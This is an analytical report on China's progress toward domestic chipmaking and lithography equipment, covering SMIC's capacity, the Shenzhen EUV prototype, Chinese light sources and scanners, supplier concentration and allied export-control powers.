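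The pattern suggests that money alone does not remove the barrier. Chinese firms have gained most where the tools are simpler or where they could buy an established company. As with China's 35 technologies, though, uneven subsidies and export controls make it hard to tell how much of the difference in gains is due to technical difficulty.

### When a state ignores the cost

A state that accepts losses for the sake of security may find the money easily. Patel and colleagues think China's advanced fabs would lose money without subsidies, but they describe the sums as tiny compared with what China has given its steel, solar and electric car industries. The state can also override companies' commercial interests. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its two most advanced processes to a rival, Hua Hong, because the government told it to.

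Export controls have helped SMIC pass its higher costs on to its customers. Chinese designers of AI chips cannot legally use TSMC for their best products, so they have few alternatives when SMIC raises its prices. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's net profit nearly tripled to $479 million in the second quarter of 2026, about 16 percent of its revenue. Revenue rose again the next quarter to $3.19 billion, with 90.8 percent of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC does not publish separate results for its advanced lines, which may still lose money, but the company as a whole is profitable making chips without EUV.

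The usual reply is that a subsidy can cover the cost of a ruined wafer but cannot recover the machine time spent on it. If SMIC's yield is a third of TSMC's, it has to process three wafers to get as many working chips as TSMC gets from one. SMIC would then need three times as much capacity at every step, which it may not have.

Capacity seems to be short. SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this shortage as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability.

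How fast it will ease is uncertain, and Improve the News Foundation has collected conflicting reports. In February 2026 Nikkei Asia put China's output of relatively advanced chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. Two months earlier another outlet had put SMIC's advanced capacity alone at 60,000. The reports may be counting different processes. At a third of TSMC's yield, 100,000 Chinese wafers would produce as many working chips as about 33,000 from TSMC.

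The limit on volume is therefore not permanent. A state that ignores cost can make up for poor yield by running more wafers, if it can get the machines. At 40 immersion exposures per wafer, 100,000 wafers a month would take only about 40 of China's roughly 350 immersion scanners, and for now China can still import some new ones. If suppliers stopped those sales, SMIC would depend much more on improving its yield, because each extra wafer would take scanner time away from something else.

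## Tacit know-how, and China's lithography programme

China could also respond to a ban on scanner sales by building its own, but few people outside ASML, Nikon and their suppliers have done such work. By late 2026 China was making its first immersion scanners for fabs to test, and a laboratory in Shenzhen had a machine that produced EUV light. If tacit know-how is as strong a barrier as Khan and others believe, China will be slow to get from these machines to ones that work on a production line.

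### What a drawing leaves out

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, introduced the distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can write down, and tacit knowledge. He wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to state the rule for steering out of a fall. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi recalled a machine for blowing light bulbs that was imported to Hungary and failed to produce a flawless bulb for a whole year, although an identical machine worked well in Germany.

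Much of what a company needs to know about EUV scanners is explicit. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) notes that ASML's route to EUV is extensively documented. For example, ASML tried to fuel its light source with xenon before turning to tin, so Chinese engineers can skip xenon. In the design that worked, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, creating plasma that gives off EUV light. Mirrors direct the light to the mask and then to the wafer, all in a vacuum because air absorbs EUV.

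Making the mirrors is much harder to learn from documents. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* calls the projection mirror the smoothest surface humans have ever made. Polishers have to repeatedly measure and correct the surface, and engineers then have to align the mirrors with one another. Small losses at each mirror compound. If light reflects off 11 surfaces on its way to the wafer and each reflects 70 percent of it, about 2 percent arrives. If each reflects 65 percent, less than 1 percent arrives, and every exposure takes more than twice as long.

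Running the light source reliably also takes long practice. Hitting tin droplets for a few minutes proves that the method works, but a fab needs steady light for months, during which tin debris gradually dirties the nearest mirror.

Some of the learning can happen only in a customer's fab. When a wafer has a fault, the scanner, the photoresist or a later etching step may be responsible, and engineers from the toolmaker and the fab have to find the cause together. According to AI Futures Project, the TSMC director responsible for EUV described ASML and TSMC as "one team".

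### CSET's 2021 study and forecast

In March 2021 CSET published a study of how China might catch up in chipmaking equipment. It named five "accelerants":

- **Components**, such as lasers and optics, which toolmakers buy from other companies. Imports would save Chinese toolmakers years of work.
- **Subsidies**, which CSET expected to exceed what the young industry could use efficiently.
- **Explicit knowledge**, which Chinese firms could get by taking machines apart or stealing trade secrets.
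- **Tacit know-how**, which engineers take with them when they change jobs.
- **Collaboration with fabs**, whose engineers test a new machine and tell its maker what is wrong with it.

CSET estimated that about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for toolmakers outside China. Few returned to China, but those who did brought valuable experience and often got top jobs. The small number of returnees offers limited protection, since one specialist can train a whole team. CSET recommended tighter controls on technical data but lighter use of "deemed export" rules, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export. Strict rules could push Chinese engineers out of American companies and send their know-how to China.

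Seven industry experts whom CSET surveyed that year rated skilled people as the most important thing Chinese toolmakers lacked. According to AI Futures Project, they considered skilled people about as important as investment, blueprints and machines to reverse-engineer combined. Khan's similar 2019 claim isn't really independent support, because it also drew on CSET's research.

Chinese toolmakers also had trouble finding fabs willing to work with them, which deprived them of revenue and feedback. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics, not industrial engineers, had checked the country's lithography machines, and that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its fab.

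The forecast people most often associate with CSET comes from Khan's January 2021 plan, in which he did not expect a commercial Chinese EUV scanner for at least ten years. This has held for nearly six years and has just over four to run. The expert survey is harder to score because its question was when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry. Khan called such an industry "very unlikely" in 2019, and China still does not have one.

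### The Shenzhen prototype

The strongest evidence that China could beat the forecast is Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025). Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a bus. The team had failed to match ASML's size, then built a much larger machine to get more power. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip when the report was published.

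Former ASML engineers built the prototype by copying ASML's machines, and Reuters' sources said this would have been nearly impossible without the engineers. Many were Chinese-born and had recently retired, so they had less to lose professionally. One recruit received a signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues in the laboratory who were also using aliases.

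China began a wider effort to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000). Hiring people with tacit know-how is very cheap compared with the subsidies China already pays. A hundred recruits at $700,000 each would cost $70 million, less than the price of one ASML immersion scanner.

Governments also find it hard to stop know-how from leaving with engineers. Customs officers cannot inspect what an engineer remembers, and European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former employees. Courts have trouble helping once someone is in China. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but the engineer declared bankruptcy and still works in Beijing with government support. ASML mainly protects its EUV knowledge by letting only selected employees see it.

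The project also has about 100 recent graduates taking apart and reassembling EUV and DUV parts. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a part earns a bonus. AI Futures Project thinks people gain explicit knowledge by dismantling a machine and some tacit knowledge by reassembling it. A graduate who realigns a part by hand will learn things about it that drawings don't show.

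Even after its hiring, the team still needed foreign parts. According to Reuters' sources, it salvaged components from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries and used restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. The prototype still lagged behind ASML's machines, mainly because of its optics. A state institute in Changchun fed EUV light into the machine's optical system, which still needed a lot of work.

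The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Meeting either date would not refute Khan's forecast, because a laboratory machine that makes a few chips is still far from a commercial scanner. As of August 2026 the machine had not exposed a wafer, according to James. *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026) reports that in October a senior Huawei executive, Richard Yu, acknowledged that China still relied on DUV while its researchers worked on EUV.

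### Immersion scanners in Chinese fabs

China has got further with immersion DUV. In 2025, SMIC began testing a scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company with links to Huawei. In July 2026, a source told Reuters that another Shanghai company, the state-owned Aishengna, had started production after absorbing teams from Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). Aishengna planned to build about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that it had delivered its first five by the end of July, which would be the whole year's planned output.

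ASML sells about 130 immersion scanners a year, so five is very few, but making advanced chips does not take many. If an ASML scanner on a 7 nm line handles an illustrative 2,500 wafers a month, 25 machines could handle about 62,000 a month, slightly more than the highest recent estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity. Even a mediocre scanner could print a chip's easier layers and free an ASML machine for the harder ones.

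The figure of 62,000 depends on the Chinese scanners being as good as ASML's, and nobody has published the measurements that would show that they are. For ASML's best immersion machines, James gives a throughput of 330 wafers an hour and an overlay of 2.5 nm, which is the error in lining up one layer with the layer below. Overlay matters especially to SMIC, which multiplies lines that are only 32 nm apart and then has to cut them in the right places.

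Other evidence suggests the Chinese machines are well behind. Reuters' source said they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng design with an ASML model from 2008, and the bank UBS thinks China's lithography is about where ASML's was in 2004. UBS still expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion scanners within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

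These scanners also depend on foreign parts. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, cites a Financial Times report that the flagship machine has projection lenses from Germany's Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. James adds that many critical components come from Japan and that late deliveries kept the 2026 target at about five scanners. China may have learned to assemble and tune an immersion scanner without learning to make its most difficult part.

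Chinese fabs are now trying domestic scanners, which is the bigger change since CSET's study. The rule that at least half of a fab's new equipment must be domestic gives them a reason to, and Huawei is also pushing them. It invests in lithography suppliers, helps place their machines at SMIC and tests the new scanner on its own production lines. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, describes Huawei's role as project management for thousands of vendors and customers.

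A fab that is ordered to install a scanner can comply but use it only for undemanding work. AI Futures Project found little information about how widely SMIC was testing the Yuliangsheng machine or on which layers. A toolmaker learns much less about 7 nm production from printing the wires near the top of a chip than from printing the transistors at the bottom.

In November 2026 SMEE exhibited new lithography machines. It said that more than 90 percent of the key components in its machines for wafer fabs were domestic and that these machines were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That percentage can be misleading, because the remaining components may include the lenses.

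SMEE's record is another reason for caution. It announced an immersion scanner in 2023 that no fab is known to have used. AI Futures Project says SMEE's 90 nm scanner has had no commercial sales since the 2011 prototype, although James reports that SMEE was mass-producing it in 2025. In December 2025 the company won a government contract for a scanner with an overlay error of 15 nm, six times that of ASML's best immersion machines. That scanner is for much older chips, but it gives some idea of what SMEE can reliably deliver.

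### A 15-watt light source

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source at an industrial fair. It produces just over 15 watts and can run continuously for 100 hours, according to *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) on the Hungarian technology site HardverFokusz.hu. The company says 90 percent of the parts are Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production three to five years away and names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

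Power matters because photoresist needs a certain dose of light, and a weaker source takes longer to deliver it. Suppose that a scanner with a 600-watt source spends 8 seconds exposing each wafer and another 8 seconds moving and aligning it. The output with other sources would then be:

Wafers per hour = 3,600 ÷ (8 × 600 ÷ power in watts + 8)

| Light source | Power | Wafers per hour on these assumptions |
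|---|---|---|
| Langdao Silex prototype, 2026 | 15 W | 11 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, laboratory source | About 100 W | 64 |
| ASML, 2018 | 250 W | 132 |
| ASML, current production | About 600 W | 225 |

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's lithography leap*, a set of forecasting questions on China's progress, sets the threshold for high-volume EUV production at 90 wafers an hour. On these assumptions, a scanner would need a 150-watt source to reach that rate. The Harbin source is close to that power, but the calculation assumes that the rest of the machine is as good as ASML's. If the mirrors reflected 65 percent of the light instead of 70 percent, a scanner with the Harbin source would process only about 31 wafers an hour.

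Raising the power takes more than a bigger laser. Langdao's source turns a little over 2 percent of its laser's energy into usable EUV light. At that rate, a 600-watt source would need a laser of nearly 30,000 watts, and the extra energy would produce more heat and debris. A separate team under Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, has reached 3.42 percent. James puts the minimum for commercial use at about 5.5 percent, at which a 600-watt source would need a laser of about 11,000 watts.

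Reliability may be the larger gap. A hundred hours is about four days, and chipmakers expect their scanners to work nearly all the time. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that China will have made meaningful progress once its source is powerful enough, reliable and not too dirty. He had no doubt that this was technically feasible and thought the only question was when China would achieve it.

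Chinese laboratories and companies also have reasons to announce results early. According to CSIS, good news helps local governments, universities and firms win recognition and money from Beijing. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, sees the announcements as a message to Washington that export controls are useless and should end. Ahn has yet to hear of a fab using an older kind of lithography machine, which China announced some years ago, in mass production. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV scanner within the next decade.

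### From prototype to production

A prototype shows that a design can work. The machine must then run real wafers for months, at a useful speed and with few errors and breakdowns, before a fab will accept it. To sell it in volume, its maker must build dozens that behave alike, with a steady supply of parts and enough engineers to maintain them. JP Morgan analysts cited by The Straits Times likewise distinguish producing "a handful of immersion DUV tools" from producing tools fit for high-volume manufacturing.

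ASML took a long time to get through these stages with EUV, even with the leading chipmakers as customers.

| Stage | ASML's EUV | Chinese immersion DUV | Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 2001 | By 2025 | 2025 |
| Machine at a chipmaker for testing | 2010 | 2025 | Not yet |
| Machine ready for volume production | 2017 | None confirmed | Not yet |
| Products with its chips on sale | 2019 | None known | Not yet |

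AI Futures Project uses this history to forecast when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use. One method takes the time the global industry needed to go from starting work on a technology to using it commercially, and adds it to the date China started. The other matches China's latest machine to an old ASML model and adds the time ASML took to get from that model to large-scale commercial use.

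| Milestone | Counting from the start of the work | Counting from the latest machine |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV scanners making 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV scanners making 5 nm chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The second method's result depends heavily on which ASML machine the Shenzhen prototype most resembles. AI Futures Project compares it with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. Research centres used those machines to print test wafers, but the Shenzhen prototype had not printed any. If it is closer to ASML's 2001 prototype, the same method gives 2044, since 19 years passed between that prototype and TSMC's first 5 nm chips.

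There are also good reasons to expect China to be faster. Techzine's *How close is China’s EUV project to eliminating ASML’s monopoly?* argues that Chinese engineers, unlike ASML's in 2001, know that commercial EUV is possible and have former ASML staff to guide them. They also have more money and a government that wants the machine whatever it costs. AI Futures Project adds that AI could help run simulations and write a scanner's software faster, though much of the work would still depend on physical experiments.

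ASML also had the advantage of selling its EUV machines to the world's best chipmakers, three of which invested in the company to keep the work going. SMIC has less experience and has never run an EUV line. Its yields on advanced processes are already low, which makes it harder to tell whether a fault comes from a new scanner or from something else.

The forecasts conflict less than they seem. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV scanners and "pre-commercial" EUV scanners by 2030. ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel's forecast for 2030 and AI Futures Project's for the late 2030s could both be right.

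### Whether hiring is enough

One reading of the Shenzhen project is that China has overcome the tacit know-how barrier through recruitment. ASML spent decades developing its engineers' skill, and China obtained some of it by paying a few signing bonuses. SMIC is an encouraging precedent for China. Its co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and AI Futures Project credits Liang and the engineers who followed with making SMIC a global player. American Affairs (2026), a US policy journal, goes further and declares that China is now ascendant in chipmaking equipment.

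The other reading is that the recruits brought ASML's own skills but not its suppliers', so the difficulty is now in parts of the machine that they did not make. ASML buys from about 5,100 suppliers, and an engineer who spent twenty years there may know exactly how a mirror should perform without knowing how to polish one. This would explain why Reuters' sources named optics as the main problem with the EUV prototype, and why the immersion scanners reportedly have German lenses.

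Nikon and Canon's failure to commercialise EUV suggests that experienced engineers are not enough. Both companies had made lithography machines for decades and had excellent optics. They could make the physics work, but they did not build EUV scanners that customers could use profitably. ASML did, partly because its customers helped it through more than ten years of costly development. A Chinese company cannot get that experience by recruiting from ASML, but the Chinese government can pay the company and a fab to spend ten years gaining it.

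Recruits are also scarce. CNAS (2025) argues that China has too few high-end lithography engineers to maintain its old scanners and develop new ones at the same time, so a servicing ban would slow development. @lithos_graphein expects a ban to speed it up, because the engineers would learn from the operating data. If the shortage is as serious as CNAS believes, they would have little time to study that data while fabs were waiting for repairs. The shortage should ease as the 100 graduates and others like them gain experience, so CNAS's argument is stronger for the next few years than for the 2030s.

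The second reading fits the evidence better so far, particularly for EUV. Tacit know-how did not stop a well-funded team from building a prototype, and it may not stop China from making adequate immersion scanners by the early 2030s, but it does seem to have kept the most demanding parts out of reach. James suggests watching for production wafers from an Aishengna scanner with published speed and yield, for deliveries close to the 20 planned for 2027, and for a first exposed wafer in Shenzhen. A Chinese projection lens in a scanner that SMIC uses for its finest layers would be stronger evidence, because no recruit from ASML could have brought it.

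## Supplier concentration, and the need for allies

Supplier concentration is the easiest of the four criteria to measure. But counting suppliers does not show how well a buyer could manage without them, or whether their governments would all block sales.

### Market shares

The most useful public figures are in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, a database built on CSET's research. Lin's guide uses the original version and dates its figures to around 2021, but the Observatory's change log indicates that most were for 2019. An update in July 2025 replaced most of them with 2024 figures. CSET's analysis of the update does not give a share for every item, so this table uses both versions.

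| Input | Share of world sales by suppliers' home country | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV scanners | Netherlands 91 percent, Japan 9 percent | Original |
| Machines that coat wafers with photoresist | Japan 96 percent | Original |
| Electron-beam mask writers | Japan 91 percent | Original |
| Wafer handlers | Japan 88 percent | Original |
| Wafer bonding and aligning tools | Austria 83 percent, Germany 13 percent | Original |
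| Advanced photomasks | Japan 53 percent, United States 40 percent, Taiwan 7 percent | Original |
| All lithography tools | Netherlands 79 percent, Japan 17 percent | 2024 |
| Physical vapour deposition tools | United States 86 percent, China 10 percent | 2024 |
| Chemical vapour deposition tools | United States 78 percent, China 7 percent | 2024 |
| Dry etching tools | United States 59 percent, Japan 29 percent, China 11 percent | 2024 |

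The database assigns each company to the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a machine that Applied Materials builds in Singapore counts as American. Mattson, a toolmaker based in the United States but owned by the Chinese state, now counts as Chinese, though the original version seems to have treated it as American. Fabs use rapid thermal processing tools at several steps. Lin puts the American share of the market for these tools at 90 percent, but Mattson is one of the three companies that made up that share, so part of this apparent American chokepoint was already Chinese-owned.

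The figures also leave out tools that a conglomerate makes only for its own use, such as any that Huawei builds solely for its own fabs. China may therefore be less dependent on foreign suppliers than its market share suggests.

### The concentration index

Economists usually summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

Index = (first supplier's share)² + (second supplier's share)² + …

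With shares in percent, a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Squaring the shares gives large suppliers more weight. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced a similar measure in a 1945 book about how Germany had used trade to pressure its neighbours. He wanted to know how far a country's trade depended on a few partners, but economists now mostly use the index to study competition between firms.

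For immersion scanners, the original shares give:

91² + 9² = 8,281 + 81 = 8,362

Wafer handlers are almost as concentrated. Japan's 88 percent share contributes 7,744, and the remaining 12 percent adds about 30 to 140, depending on how the other countries divide it, so the total is at most about 7,890. The Explorer marks a market as highly concentrated if one country has more than 75 percent of it, so both items get the darkest shade on its chart.

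A refusal to sell scanners would hurt a buyer much more than a refusal to sell wafer handlers, which are relatively simple and which Chinese firms already make. Only ASML and Nikon make immersion scanners for mass production, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners*. China's new scanners are still unproven on a production line.

The scanner market has since become more concentrated. Nikon sold 11 immersion scanners in the year to March 2024 (van Gerven, 2025, *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion*), but none in the year to March 2026. The index based on that year's sales would be 10,000, because ASML made every sale outside China. Nikon can still make the machines, so this did not give the Dutch government sole leverage.

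Nikon is also trying to return to the market. It plans to deliver a prototype of a new immersion scanner, compatible with ASML's systems, to a major chipmaker by 2027. Its chief executive, Yasuhiro Ohmura, said in 2026 that orders were close and that Nikon could charge less than ASML because it makes many of its own parts. Van Gerven (2026), in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business*, points out that a Nikon scanner would have to line up its patterns with layers printed by an ASML machine, which is difficult. But a Chinese fab that could no longer buy from ASML would have a strong reason to try anyway, and the Japanese government would then decide whether Nikon could sell to it.

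### A formula for leverage

Market share therefore needs to be combined with a measure of how hard the item is to replace. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) offers a way to do this. It defines power as the ability to make a foreign government or company do something it would otherwise refuse to do. The target will comply only if complying would hurt it less than the punishment, so the loss a threat would cause sets the upper limit on what the threatening country can demand.

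For a complete refusal to sell, their formula is:

Loss = β × 1 ÷ (σ − 1) × log(1 ÷ (1 − Ω))

The loss is the fall in the logarithm of the target's output. The three terms on the right are:

- **Ω (omega)** is the share of the target's total spending that goes on the goods it would lose. It combines the input's weight in costs with the sellers' joint share. If scanners account for 10 percent of spending and the sellers who refuse supply 91 percent of them, Ω is 9.1 percent.
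- **σ (sigma)** is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the target can use other inputs instead. The formula applies when σ is above 1. As σ falls towards 1, the loss grows without limit, and at 1 or below the target cannot produce anything without the missing input.
- **β (beta)** is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly output responds to the total quantity of inputs. At 0.8, losing 10 percent of every input reduces output by about 8 percent.

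With β at 0.8, the formula gives these losses of output:

| Ease of substitution (σ) | Input is 1 percent of spending | Input is 10 percent of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 percent | 8 percent |
| 1.1 | 8 percent | 57 percent |
| 1.01 | 55 percent | Nearly everything |

An input's share of the buyer's costs matters a lot when the buyer has reasonable substitutes. Without them, losing a cheap input such as photoresist can be just as damaging as losing an expensive one. Clayton and colleagues apply the same point to ASML, whose machines give leverage only while China cannot buy or make close substitutes.

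The formula also suggests that the last few suppliers matter more than their market share implies. Suppose a fab treats scanners from different countries as imperfect substitutes, with σ at 2. The effective cost of its lithography rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − joint share of the sellers who refuse). If sellers with half the market refuse, the cost doubles. At 91 percent it is about 11 times as high, and at 99 percent it is 100 times as high. A Dutch ban on immersion scanners would be severe without Japan, but far more severe if Japan joined.

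These numbers are only illustrative. The published formula uses the same σ for every input, although a fab could replace an ASML scanner with a Nikon one much more easily than it could replace lithography with something else. It also assumes the remaining sellers can supply any amount at the old price. Nikon could not suddenly build a hundred scanners a year, so a Dutch ban would probably hurt more at first than the formula predicts.

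The formula describes a single moment, which is a bigger limitation for judging whether a chokepoint is robust. Clayton and colleagues add an earlier stage in which firms can prepare for a threat. Firms that expect a supplier to cut them off make more of the input at home, which weakens the threat before anyone carries it out. An offer of aid has less of this effect, because losing it would leave the target no worse off than before the offer. This supports, in theory, the argument that refusing to sell encourages design-out, but it does not show how quickly a country could replace something as hard to make as a scanner.

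### Which governments have to agree

A fab needs every kind of tool, so it is enough for governments to control every good source of one tool that China cannot replace. The Netherlands can do this alone with EUV scanners. Japan might be able to do it with the machines that coat wafers with photoresist, since Lin describes those made in Germany, China and South Korea as less advanced. The United States and Japan would both have to restrict dry etching tools, and Chinese companies could still supply many of them.

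When companies in several countries sell the same tool, any one of their governments can undo a control by letting its company take the extra orders. Each government also has a reason to hope the others will act first. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China without help from the countries that make advanced memory chips and chipmaking equipment.

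Delay alone can considerably weaken export controls. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their equipment controls in March 2023, but Japan's did not take effect until July and the Dutch ones until September. According to a Financial Times analysis cited in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025), China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

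### What allied law allows

The United States can restrict items, buyers, uses and the services that Americans provide, and it can apply its controls to the whole of China. Its allies mostly built their export laws around international agreements on weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement keeps the main list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Adding an item to that list can take three years and requires every member, including Russia, to agree. The arrangement's founding document also forbids it from targeting any one country.

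Allied governments can also act outside these agreements, but their powers vary. The table shows the position that CSIS described in March 2025.

| Government | Can it restrict more chipmaking tools by itself? | Can it block sales to named companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, for reasons of public security | Only through sanctions |
| Germany | Yes, through a national list | Only through sanctions |
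| Japan | Yes, under a trade law of 1949 | Yes, but its list covers weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| South Korea | Possibly, if it acts with a smaller group of countries | Yes, but its list follows UN sanctions |
| Taiwan | Yes, with 12 categories of wafer-making equipment restricted for China | Yes |

In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted companies, so it has moved closer to the American approach since CSIS wrote.

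**The Netherlands** used its power to control exports of individual items for its 2023 controls and for later additions, including measuring and testing equipment in 2025. These rules do not mention China. The Dutch government considers each licence application, taking account of the machine, the buyer and the destination. The European Union cannot order it to refuse a sale, and even where EU law requires a licence, a member state can approve every application.

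Germany added inspection and dry etching equipment to its national export control list in July 2024, partly to match American rules. German officials told CSIS that their export controls apply in principle to all countries, and that singling out one country would require sanctions. Every member state must agree to EU sanctions.

**Japan** restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023 and announced more controls in January 2025. It reportedly did not adopt a presumption of denial in 2023, so a Japanese toolmaker could still win approval for a sale that American officials would normally refuse. Japan also had a lot of sales to lose, because China bought about half of its exports of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024.

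**South Korea** could once restrict only items listed in established international agreements. A 2024 amendment seems to let it join smaller groups, such as the one formed by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, but by March 2025 it had not adopted similar controls on chipmaking equipment. China had bought about 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports in 2022, and the South Korean government feared retaliation. But a separate law requires companies to get approval before exporting any of 76 "national core technologies". According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, South Korea has often used this law to keep technology out of China even when the technology had no link to weapons.

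**Taiwan** also has strong powers outside its export law. It limits investment in Chinese fabs and requires many engineers who work on core technologies to get approval before travelling to China. These rules can slow the loss of tacit know-how, but engineers do not always have to travel to share it. Taiwanese researchers found that the Chinese company Bitmain had engineers working for it remotely from Taiwan.

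A lack of legal power explains only part of the gap between American and allied controls. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their 2023 controls under existing laws, and CSIS concludes that political will and enforcement matter too. Washington's ability to negotiate may also have weakened. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many experienced negotiators and cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments.

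### Reaching goods made abroad

The foreign direct product rule lets Washington fill some of these gaps itself. Until 2022, Chinese companies could get controlled American equipment and spare parts without a licence by going through foreign partners. Successive extensions of the rule were meant to stop this. Since December 2024 it has covered certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains even one American chip. Because a chip made on American machines counts as American, CSIS concludes that effectively every chip in the world qualifies.

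The rule also puts pressure on allied governments. In December 2024 the United States applied it to chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, which it judged to lack equivalent controls, but left open an exemption if South Korea adopted them. The MATCH Act would put similar pressure on the Netherlands over ASML.

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across many relationships. The United States does this through the foreign direct product rule, which uses foreign companies' dependence on American technology to restrict what they sell to China. The rule can therefore make up for an ally's missing legal powers only while those companies still need that technology.

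ECIPE's *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation* warns that unilateral controls will weaken over time as companies design out American parts. The December 2024 version of the rule makes the controls harder to avoid, because a toolmaker that removes every American part will still need chips, and almost all chips come from fabs that use American machines. But such a broad rule is difficult to enforce. American officials would have to punish companies in friendly countries for selling products with very little American content, and might then need those countries' help with the next set of controls.

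Japan's 2019 controls on exports to South Korea show what companies can do when a country has no such rule. Japanese firms moved production of the restricted chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries. This was legal, but it defeated much of the purpose of the controls.

The foreign direct product rule is also supposed to cover American toolmakers' plants abroad. Nikkei Asia found that China's imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States fell to an eight-year low in 2025, while those from Singapore and Malaysia reached record highs. The United States looks like a declining supplier in customs data because they record where a machine was shipped from. American firms still dominate several markets in the Explorer, which records where a company has its headquarters.

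Neither measure fully captures American leverage. China still depends on machines designed by American companies, and Washington can punish those companies if they break its rules. But officials in Singapore and Malaysia are better placed to inspect the shipments, so enforcement increasingly depends on two governments that were not part of the 2023 deal with Japan and the Netherlands.

### Optics, lasers and light sources

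Controls on whole machines stop Chinese fabs from buying scanners, but Chinese toolmakers can still use foreign components to build their own scanners. Some of those components are chokepoints themselves, including Zeiss's optics, Trumpf's lasers for EUV, and the DUV light sources from Cymer and Gigaphoton. An outside supplier could equip a competitor to ASML by selling it such components.

Testimony to Congress in November 2025 described such components as less tightly controlled than whole machines. The gap goes back at least to the 2023 deal. Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would not include controls specific to producing chipmaking equipment in China. The United States had introduced such controls in October 2022. Chinese toolmakers that lost their American suppliers could therefore still turn to Japanese and European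 ones.

The United States has tried to narrow this gap. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that senior American officials had asked Germany to block shipments to China of Zeiss components needed for advanced chips, but that the German government was reluctant. A complete ban on foreign lithography components would need the agreement of Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which is more governments than a ban on scanners would need.

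Supporters think the extra effort would be worthwhile. Alex Rubin, a former China analyst at the CIA, told Nikkei Asia that controls on components "definitely make sense". He compared Chinese toolmakers with the makers of China's C919 airliner, who assemble it with American and European parts while trying to compete with Boeing and Airbus. In Clayton and colleagues' formula, withholding parts from a Chinese scanner maker would keep σ low for longer, because Chinese fabs would wait longer for a good substitute for ASML's machines.

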